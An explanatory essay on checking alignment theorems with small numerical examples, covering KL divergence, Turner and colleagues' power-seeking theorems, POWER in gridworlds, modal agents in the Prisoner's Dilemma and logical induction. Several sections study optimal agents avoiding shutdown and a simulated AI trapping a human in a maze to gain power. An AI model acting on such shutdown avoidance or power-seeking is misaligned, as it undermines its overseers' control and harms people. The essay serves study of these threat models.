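# Small worked examples and numerical checks as tests of alignment theorems

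## What is a numerical check of an alignment theorem?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field is experimental, but some researchers define an idealised agent or learner mathematically and prove what follows from the definition. An alignment theorem is a result of this kind. Checking one numerically means choosing a specific case that the theorem covers, filling in all the numbers, and computing whether the conclusion holds there.

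The theorems being checked are general and ambitious. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many decision problems, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gave conditions under which a concept in one agent's model of the world must translate into another agent's model, provided the two agents make the same predictions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences nobody has yet proved or refuted, and showed that those probabilities become consistent with one another in the limit.

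Few people read proofs of alignment theorems line by line. Much of this work appears as preprints and forum posts, and an expert may never check the argument unless the piece is among the most popular. Proofs can go unchecked even in ordinary mathematics, which has far more readers. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied a paper by Vladimir Voevodsky in seminars and built on it. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma could not be salvaged as stated only in 1999–2000, when Pierre Deligne took notes at his lectures and checked every step. A small computation can't replace that kind of check, but it takes an afternoon or less and requires understanding only the definitions, not the proof.

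### Refuting and confirming

Nearly all these theorems are claims about every object of some kind, such as every decision problem or every probability distribution. An instance is one such object with its numbers filled in. An instance that meets the theorem's assumptions but violates its conclusion is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to disprove the theorem.

Take a claim that a newcomer to information theory might well believe. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

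D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

It looks like a distance, and the distance from London to Paris is the distance from Paris to London. So perhaps KL divergence is symmetric. Let P be a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), and Q a biased one, (0.9, 0.1). Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

D(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The two numbers differ, so the claim is false.

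Suppose the tester had instead begun with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.9). Both directions give 1.758. With (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), both give 0.832. For distributions with two outcomes, the two directions agree exactly when Q equals P or is its mirror image. There are infinitely many mirror-image pairs, so the tester could keep checking them and never discover that the claim is false. A tester who picks tidy-looking cases can choose such a pair without noticing that it is an exception.

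### The quantities involved

Theorems about power-seeking use Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a model of choice with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts for 0.9³ = 0.729.

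Here is about the smallest MDP with a real decision. The agent has two policies: it can go left, into a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or right, into a corridor that gives no reward for one step and then leads to a room that gives 2 at every step. At γ = 0.9, left is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and right is worth 2 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 16.2. At γ = 0.4 the order flips, with 0.667 for left and 0.533 for right. This is a counterexample to the claim that the best policy never depends on the discount factor.

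Theorems about shared concepts need information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten, H(Y|X) is again 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, here 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

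Converted to nats, 0.531 bits is 0.368, the same figure as D(Q‖P) above. This is no accident. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, from the actual joint distribution of X and Y to the one they would have if they were independent, and in this example the arithmetic is identical. (Mutual information does happen to be symmetric in X and Y. Swapping the variables is a different operation from swapping the distributions.)

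A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly but that a model includes to explain what people do observe. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a bathroom's temperature, which helps predict both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, learning one of these signs adds little to your prediction of the other. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, gives a definition specific enough to compute with. It defines a latent by its probabilities given the observed variables, so in a small case a latent is a table of those probabilities.

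Suppose a hidden fair coin Λ comes up heads or tails, and two observers each report it with a 10% chance of error. Their reports agree 82% of the time and have 0.320 bits of mutual information, which falls to zero given Λ. The table for this latent has one row for each pair of reports and gives the probability that Λ is heads: 0.988 if both observers report heads, 0.5 if they disagree, and 0.012 if both report tails. Changing those probabilities gives a different latent over the same reports, which may explain their agreement less well.

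### Four kinds of check

The easiest check is an example worked by hand. In a good one from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch. According to their theorem, a hidden variable must nearly determine a fact if it makes two observations independent and the fact can be read off either one. Here the bias makes the batches independent, but the first batch's median can be read off the second batch only approximately. The error is a conditional entropy.

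A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median remains in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty about the median in that case is around 1 bit, so the expected uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits. This estimate takes a few minutes and would expose an answer that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that was wrong by a factor of 1.2.

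Each batch has between 0 and 1000 heads, so there are 1001² pairs of counts, about a million, and a short Python script can sum over all of them to get the exact figure of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is at most twice that, or 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell compute this bound but not the uncertainty itself, which is about 0.041 bits. It is smaller than 0.058 by a factor of roughly √2 because the bias, unlike a second batch of flips, has no sampling noise. The theorem therefore holds in this example, as does the tighter bound of 0.058 bits that the paper leaves as an exercise.

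The script's million outcomes all come from one instance, with one prior and one batch size, so checking them tests the theorem only on that instance. Enumerating the instances is a stronger check, and it amounts to a proof for a family of instances if the family is finite and the arithmetic is exact. But the number of cases grows quickly. An MDP with 3 states and 2 actions in each has 8 deterministic policies, while one with 20 states and 4 actions in each has about a trillion. Probabilities are harder to enumerate because they vary continuously, so any grid leaves gaps. A joint distribution over three binary variables consists of eight probabilities that sum to 1. There are 19,448 such distributions in steps of a tenth and about 26 billion in steps of a hundredth.

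Random sampling avoids enumerating every instance by drawing some from the whole range. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) tested a newly proved bound this way on three binary variables, and the bound passed. A reader of the post then had a language model write a separate search for counterexamples, which found none, and admitted to not having read the code. Such checks now take almost no effort, but a bug in the checker can also produce a pass. The obvious precaution is to run the same code on a claim already known to be false and see whether the claim fails.

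A less obvious weakness is that random samples can miss the cases most likely to break a claim. If someone draws distributions over eight outcomes uniformly at random, the chance that a single outcome holds more than 99% of the probability is about 8 in 100 trillion. In practice, such a test never includes these lopsided distributions, where claims about KL divergence tend to be most fragile. Moving Q in the coin example from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.999, 0.001) widens the gap between the two directions of the divergence, which become 2.76 and 0.685 nats.

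An optimiser can be used to search for violations of a claim. The tester defines a number that measures how badly an instance violates the claim, and a program adjusts the instance to increase it. For example, if P is fixed as the fair coin and the number is D(P‖Q) − D(Q‖P), the program would drive Q toward certainty, where the difference grows without limit. Of the four kinds of check, this is the hardest to set up, and its passes are the hardest to interpret, because the program may have stopped at a local maximum, and a real violation can look like rounding error when probabilities are very small. Lorell also ran a search of this kind, using gradient ascent, on the bound in Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). It found no violation, but a computed counterexample later refuted the theorem.

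### Statement and proof

These checks test a theorem's statement and can miss errors in its proof. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid step. Recomputing 16/64 will never reveal the error, because the statement is true. The error shows up when the step is treated as a universal claim, that one may always cancel a shared digit, and tried on other fractions. Cancelling the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4, but 12/24 equals 1/2.

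*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that whenever a latent of a certain loose kind exists, one of a stricter kind also exists, with a comparable error. Its proof relied on a resampling theorem that turned out to be false. After Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that flaw, one of them spent much of a week searching for counterexamples to the larger claim. The search failed because the claim was true. A new, machine-checked proof established it a year later, though with a much larger constant. Testing only the larger claim would not have exposed the flaw in the original proof, which was found through a counterexample to one of its steps.

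Sometimes, conversely, a proof is sound but proves the wrong statement. The proof assistant Lean is a program that uses a small trusted core to check every step of a formal proof. But *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that a person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the informal theorem, and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. Small instances help with that judgement because they show what the definitions imply in a case where the right answer is already known.

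Numerical checks also show how far an informal summary departs from its theorem. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sums up the result of Turner and colleagues as "States with more options have more power". Read literally, that is false. If the only reward an agent could ever want lies in a dead end, the agent has the most power there, under Turner and colleagues' definition. The formal theorem is a claim about "most" ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. It compares how many favour the state with more options with how many favour the other, and the dead-end case is one that favours the other. A tester who worked from the summary would mistake this case for a counterexample to the theorem.

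## How is a claim about power-seeking checked on a small decision problem?

The power-seeking theorems apply to an agent that follows an optimal policy in an MDP with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, attach a reward to each state, and ask which action is best as the rewards change. Each policy has a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose the agent must choose between actions a and b, and that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list available after b into a list available after a. By this symmetry, a "contains a copy" of b, meaning that every option after b has a counterpart after a. If the agent also has no other way of reaching the states involved, then a is optimal at least as often as b for most reward functions, at every discount factor.

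"Most" again refers to the distinct ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. For every starting reward function, there must be at least as many shuffles for which a is optimal and b isn't as shuffles for which b is optimal and a isn't, so an even split counts as "most". The general version shuffles probability distributions over reward functions, and a single reward function is the simplest case. All shuffles count equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

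The proof pairs each shuffle of the rewards under which b beats a with a different shuffle under which a beats b. The paired shuffle comes from swapping the rewards of the matched states. After the swap, the agent can get after a what it used to get after b, while b is worth no more than a was before, so a now beats b.

A second theorem covers average reward per step, which is what matters to an agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up. This theorem requires a copy only among the states or loops in which the agent can settle, however long it takes to reach them, so it applies to far more environments. Turner and colleagues use it to conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

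### Six orders of three payoffs

Suppose the agent has the earlier choice between a room on the left, L, and a corridor on the right, but the corridor now leads to a choice of two rooms, R1 and R2. As before, each room gives a fixed payoff at every step and the corridor gives nothing. The agent stays forever in whichever room it enters. Multiplying all values by (1 − γ)/γ preserves their order and makes going left worth L and going right worth γ × max(R1, R2).

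There are six ways to put the payoffs 1, 0.9 and 0 in the three rooms. The two rooms on the right are interchangeable, so the six reduce to three cases of two orders each:

| Payoff on the left | Payoffs on the right | Right is worth, at γ = 0.95 | Best action | Right is worth, at γ = 0.8 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.855 | left | 0.72 | left |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0 | 0.95 | right | 0.8 | left |
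| 0 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.95 | right | 0.8 | right |

Right is optimal in 4 of the 6 orders at a discount factor of 0.95, but in only 2 at 0.8. The change comes at γ = 0.9, where a reward of 1 discounted by one step equals an immediate reward of 0.9.

The result at γ = 0.8 is consistent with the theorem for discounted rewards, which applies only when the right side contains a copy of the left side's options. Here it doesn't, because going left gives reward from the first step, while going right always spends a step in the corridor. Someone who remembered the theorem as "more options are usually better" would miss this condition and take the result for a counterexample. The theorem for average reward does apply, and under average reward right wins by 4 to 2. Adding a corridor on the left makes the discounted theorem apply too. Both sides then lose the same factor of γ, and right wins by 4 to 2 at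 every discount factor.

The example simplifies the paper's setting, though. It shuffles payoffs among three rooms, whereas Turner and colleagues shuffle rewards among all the states, which here number five, including the starting state and the corridor. If the corridor's reward is C, going right is worth (1 − γ)C + γ × max(R1, R2). There are 20 ways to place a 1, a 0.9 and three zeros in five states. Going right is best in 14 of them at γ = 0.95 and in 12 at γ = 0.8, so the apparent counterexample disappears.

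The claim can fail without its assumption. The rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and −5 also have 20 arrangements. At γ = 0.8, left alone is best in 9, right alone is best in 7, and the other 4 are ties. The penalty lowers the value of going right more because an agent that goes right can avoid a bad room but not a bad corridor. At any discount factor below 1, a large enough penalty makes left best in more arrangements than right. At 0.95, replacing −5 with −20 is enough.

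Random sampling would probably have missed this. If a tester draws all five rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, right is best with probability 1/2 + γ/6. L is uniform, so the chance that it falls below right's value is the average of that value. This probability is above one half at every positive discount factor, so the false claim would pass the test.

Experts can drop the assumption too. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of these theorems, discusses an eight-state example from Turner and colleagues. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Each side has an entrance that leads to two further states, and the agent can move between those two. It can stay in either of them on the right, but in only one of them on the left. According to Thorstad, going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down, for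 most shuffles and at any discount factor.

But the agent can't stay in the left entrance, so going left doesn't contain a copy of shutting down. A counterexample takes eight arrangements. Give seven of the states a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0:

- If the zero is in the left entrance, or in the one state on the left where the agent can stay, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't.
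- If the zero is in the shutdown state, going left is optimal and shutting down isn't.
- In the other five arrangements, both are optimal.

Shutdown is favored 2 to 1 at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. With average reward, a reward of zero in the entrance state makes no difference, and the count is tied at 1 to 1, as the theorem allows. Thorstad's main objections concern whether such results apply to trained systems and how much the results depend on how one divides the world into states. Neither objection relies on this step.

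For average reward, a count on the same example gives a stronger result than the original theorem. The agent can settle in four single states: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. If their rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orderings, so avoiding it is optimal in at least the other 18. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that three quarters is a lower bound for every reward function in the example, compared with one half in the original theorem. The paper suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states to end up in, perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

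### Computing POWER

Turner and colleagues also define how much power a state gives the agent. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

where V\*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward it gets just for starting there, and E is an average over reward functions. The agent has no control over R(s), which is why the formula subtracts it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

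POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. A common choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent can then move at once to any of k states and stay there, POWER is the average of the largest of k draws. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, so that average is

∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

This gives 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each extra option adds less than the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.01.

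At every discount factor in the left–right example, room L has a POWER of 1/2 and the corridor has a POWER of 2/3. The corridor therefore has more POWER even at γ = 0.8, where going left was better under four of the six orders.

The formula needs adjusting if the agent can't stay where it wants. In the eight-state example, consider the state on the left where the agent can stay. Its neighbour may have a better reward, but the agent can collect that reward only every other step. Turner and colleagues calculate the POWER of this state as

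(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

Here POWER falls from 2/3 for a very impatient agent to 7/12 for a very patient one. So POWER doesn't always rise with patience, though one might guess that it does from examples in which the agent can always stay put.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds its best policy. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has an astronomical number of actions. From the first state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the second, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the first state has a POWER of 2/3 and the second has 3/4. But an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions. For that agent, the second state has a value of only 1/2, so the first state gives it more power.

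### More POWER, chosen less often

Turner and colleagues use a four-state example to show that optimal agents don't seek POWER by definition, even though POWER measures how well an agent can do.

The following layout reproduces their numbers. From the start the agent can step to A or to B. From A it can go on to B, and from B to C, and it can stay forever in any of the three. An agent in A has three places to settle, so its POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. An agent in B has two, so its POWER approaches 2/3. Yet stepping to A is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is optimal only if A has the highest reward of the three. An agent that prefers B or C can go through A, but it arrives a step later than if it had stepped straight to B.

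The payoffs 1, 0.9 and 0 confirm this at γ = 0.95, where going to A is best in 2 of the 6 orders. The margin is small with 0.9 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C, where going to B first is worth 0.95 and going to A first is worth 0.9475. At γ = 0.8, the agent in that case prefers staying in A to waiting for C, so going to A is best in 3 of the 6 orders.

The two measures give different results because POWER is an average of values, while a vote between actions records only which is better, not by how much. For a patient agent, the detour through A reduces value very little, and having A available sometimes increases it a lot. So A has the higher average but still loses two thirds of the votes.

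The example works because both actions lead to some of the same states. For average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that the two measures agree if the actions lead to separate sets of final states or loops and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set then tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER.

### Gridworld experiments

Calculations by hand soon become impractical. POWERplay, an open-source program from Gladstone AI, estimates POWER in larger environments. It draws many reward functions at random, finds the optimal policy for each by value iteration, and averages the results. Value iteration repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to, until the numbers settle.

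The simplest test is a single agent on a 3×3 grid that can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. For a very impatient agent, POWER is close to k/(k + 1), where k is the number of cells the agent can reach within one move, including its current one. This gives 5/6 in the centre, 4/5 on an edge and 3/4 in a corner. The program's estimates are also highest in the centre. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the agent can reach any of the nine cells with almost no loss from discounting, so POWER should approach 9/10 everywhere. Users can test the software against these limits before trusting it on a case with no known answer.

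A larger test uses a maze with 31 cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions and lowest in dead ends. At γ = 0.99, the highest values form a small cluster near the middle of the maze. The colours in each picture run from that picture's lowest value to its highest, so they can make small differences look large. Turner and colleagues also show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of two cells that lead directly to each other can differ by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

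Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in the maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human learns an optimal policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The human's policies then stay fixed, and the AI learns the best response to each. Harris and simonsdsuo train the AI second because they assume it learns much faster than the human. A state now consists of both agents' positions, so the 3×3 grid has 81 states and the maze has 961. Each agent has its own POWER in each state, and the experiments measure how the two values correlate across states.

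If the agents always have the same reward function, the correlation is exactly 1, since they receive the same rewards at the same time. If their reward functions are independent, the correlation is about −0.5 on the 3×3 grid, so states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment by default.

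To cover the cases in between, the experimenters gave the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. POWER is an average over reward functions, so its value in a mixture of two cases is the weighted average of its values in each. The whole curve, including the threshold, therefore follows from its two endpoints and the choice to mix them this way.

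In the maze, Harris and simonsdsuo kept the agents' rewards independent and varied the discount factor. They also compared agents that could pass through each other with agents that couldn't occupy the same cell. These are the correlations between the two agents' POWER:

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

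The ban on sharing a position made impatient agents less opposed and patient agents more so. Impatient agents both lose POWER when they stand next to each other, because each blocks one of the other's moves, so they share an interest in keeping apart. A patient AI can use the rule to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER is highest in the states where it has that option. This effect appeared quite suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. Tests limited to shorter planning horizons would have suggested that physical obstruction makes the agents less opposed.

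The correlations in the left-hand column are negative, even though those agents can't obstruct each other, because of how the experiment assigns rewards. Each of the 961 states gets its own random reward, so whenever the AI moves, it changes the rewards available to the human. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, then without obstruction the human's POWER would depend only on the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's, and the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. The values −0.54 and −0.32 therefore describe agents that each care where the other is, which readers may not expect from the phrase "independent goals".

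Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They suggest repeating the experiments with sparser rewards, which they consider more realistic.

### Exact results and estimates

The counts of 6, 8, 20 and 24 arrangements are exact, so they settle the question for one set of rewards and one discount factor. The formula k/(k + 1) is also exact. Turner and colleagues link to code that computes POWER, and the probability that an action is optimal, for small deterministic MDPs with uniform rewards. Fractions are safer than decimals even in a tiny example, because a rounding error can make a tie count as a preference for one action.

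POWERplay's figures are estimates, and some of the differences between them are small. In one pair of maze states, the human's POWER was 0.680 and 0.653 when the agents could share a cell, but 0.640 and 0.651 when they couldn't, so the order reversed. Distinguishing 0.640 from 0.651 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 2,500 independently drawn reward functions per state, if the values vary about as much as the maximum of three uniform draws.

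More samples won't reveal every mistake. Harris and simonsdsuo's printed formula for the human's POWER subtracts the AI's reward in the starting state instead of the human's. Both rewards average 1/2, so the expected result is the same either way, and only someone who reads the formula will notice the mistake.

The number of shuffles limits the size of problem that can be checked exactly. Finding the best policy for one reward function takes little computation, because value iteration doesn't have to try every policy. But if all the rewards differ, five states have 120 shuffles, eight have 40,320, twelve have 479 million and the maze's 31 cells have about 8 × 10³³. A full count is practical up to about a dozen states, and it covers only the shuffles of one reward function.

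Checking the theorem's assumption often takes less computation than checking its conclusion. The example has eight states, so there are only 764 ways to swap pairs of labels, including swapping none, and a program can try them all quickly. None of them turns shutting down into something the agent can do after going left, at any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

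## What can be computed about logical induction and agents that reason by proof?

The counts in the power-seeking examples were exact, but each covered only one set of rewards. A computation over a handful of cases can completely prove some claims about agents, while no finite computation can confirm or refute others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, worked on a theory with claims of the first kind, about agents that decide by proving things about each other, and on logical induction, a theory with claims of the second kind.

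### Agents that look for proofs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which two programs read each other's source code and then play once. If each program tried to simulate the other, the simulations would never end, so these programs search for proofs instead.

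The simplest of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection may seem equally consistent because each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, then PA proves S. FairBot's definition lets PA prove that premise when S is "both cooperate".

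Löb's theorem is hard to have intuitions about, but anyone can check the result by filling in a table. Write □A for "PA proves A". FairBot's rule against an opponent X is then

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot)

A modal agent is an agent with a rule of this kind. The rule can combine several □ statements, including ones about the opponent's moves against simpler modal agents, but it can't mention a move outside a □.

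The table has one column for each "world" in a chain numbered from 0. In each world, □A is true exactly when A is true in all earlier worlds. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every □ statement is true there, even □(1 = 2). The tester works out both agents' moves in world 0, uses them to work out the moves in world 1, and continues until the moves stop changing.

In world 0, PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. In each later world, the false statement that PA proves begins with one more "PA proves that". If PA proves only true statements, as nearly all mathematicians believe, none of these worlds is the actual one. The agents' actual moves are the ones that stop changing as the world number increases.

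When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate in world 0, because every □ statement is true there. In world 1, both cooperate again because each cooperated in the only earlier world, and the same reasoning applies to every later world. Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot cooperates in world 0 but defects from world 1 on, because DefectBot defected in world 0. A tester who checked only world 0 would wrongly conclude that FairBot cooperates with an agent that always defects.

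FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and Barasz and colleagues consider that a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. On the chain, "PA+1 proves A" means that A is true in every earlier world except world 0.

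| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

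In the last row, the two smallest cases both give the wrong answer. The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. If it used PA for both conditions, its opponents' behavior in world 0 would count against them. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot in world 0, so two copies of this variant would defect against each other from world 1 on.

### How many worlds are enough?

The table is a proof only if nothing changes after its last column, which the following argument guarantees. A □ statement can change its value only once along the chain, because □A is true through the first world where A fails and false in every later world. The moves in each world depend only on the □ statements there, and the □ statements in the next world depend only on the present ones and the present moves. So if no □ statement changes from one world to the next, nothing changes after that. If the match involves k different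 □ statements, including those in the rules of any simpler agents, the moves settle by world k.

Modal agents are therefore one of the settings where checking finitely many cases settles a general claim. Barasz and colleagues proved that the moves depend only on the agents' rules, so a single table applies to every program that implements those rules, in any programming language. Two of them also wrote a program that checked the paper's results.

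Some matches need all k worlds. Suppose FairBot plays an agent that cooperates exactly when PA does *not* prove that its opponent cooperates. The match involves two □ statements:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Its opponent | defects | defects | cooperates |

FairBot therefore exploits this opponent. Arbital's online explainer *Modal combat* works through the same match and derives a correct formula for the opponent's move, but calls it false. The formula amounts to "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent", which is true. Filling in three columns is enough to find the mistake.

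Arbital also has an exercise on whether TrollBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, cooperates with itself. It does not, because it cooperates in worlds 0 and 1 but defects from world 2 on.

No fixed number of worlds is enough for every match. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot defects in every world up to and including K. After that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated in every earlier world from K on. Against CooperateBot with K = 100, it defects in the first 101 worlds and cooperates in every later one. This is consistent with the bound, because WaitFairBot's rule contains more □ statements as K grows.

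Barasz and colleagues use this family to show that no modal agent can do well against every opponent. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot whenever K is large enough. They omit the proof for length, but the chain shows why the claim is true. Up to world K, WaitFairBot makes the same moves as DefectBot, so its opponent responds as it would to DefectBot. If the opponent has settled on defecting by world K, WaitFairBot's condition fails and WaitFairBot never cooperates. The claim covers infinitely many agents, so running matches one by one couldn't have established it.

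A new agent design is easy to test on matches with known answers, but its inventor can forget to do so. The forum post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if PA proves that its own provable cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation. The post proved that two of these agents cooperate. Its author later admitted not having tried the obvious match against DefectBot, and was surprised that proving defection there required assuming that PA is consistent. A follow-up in July 2026 was titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

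The chain confirms the claim in that title. Suppose the new agent cooperates in some world. Its rule is a single □ statement, so it must also have cooperated in all earlier worlds. The rule then requires the opponent to have cooperated in all of them too, which is FairBot's condition. Conversely, if the opponent cooperated in all earlier worlds, the new agent's condition holds.

The same author also suggested a Payorian PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that if its own defection is provable, its opponent defects. The author later suspected a fatal flaw, and checking two worlds is enough to confirm it. In world 0, everything is provable, including the agent's defection, yet FairBot cooperates. The extra condition therefore fails from world 1 on, and the agent defects against FairBot. It defects against its own copies for the same reason.

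All these results assume that the agents can find any proof, however long. A real program has to stop searching at some point. According to Barasz and colleagues, the results still hold if the limit on proof length is high enough, but the table doesn't show how high it must be.

### The logical induction criterion

Modal agents distinguish only between what is provable and what isn't, while a logical inductor has degrees of belief. In a comment on Arbital's page, a researcher calls provability logic the more restrictive of the two approaches and says they now do most of their thinking about decision theory with logical inductors. The drawback of that extra freedom is that a finite check no longer settles the main claim.

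Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 0.7 is an offer to buy or sell shares at 70 cents. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, and a slow, separate process adds newly proved theorems to a list.

A trader is a program that produces an order for each day, stating how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far. The time this takes can grow only polynomially with the day number. The function must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the order. Without this requirement, a trader could profit from the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" whatever its price, by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price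 in between.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, which may not be known yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every assignment of true or false to the sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all these assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes this as the condition that no efficient strategy with "finite risk tolerance" can make unlimited profits.

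For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that could still be worthless. On day 10 it is $5 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. Its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

### The algorithm

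Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

1. **It adds a trader.** The algorithm works through a list of every possible program paired with every polynomial time limit, taking in one more pair each day. A program that exceeds its limit, or whose output isn't a valid order, makes no trade.
2. **It limits losses.** Each trader gets a budget of $1, and separate copies of it get budgets of $2, $3 and so on. If an order could take a copy over its budget, the algorithm scales the order down. Otherwise a reckless trader's losses could hide a clever trader's profits.
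3. **It combines the orders.** The algorithm adds all the orders together as if they came from one combined trader, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. **It searches for prices.** On day n, the algorithm tries one set of fractional prices after another until it finds one at which the combined trader can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

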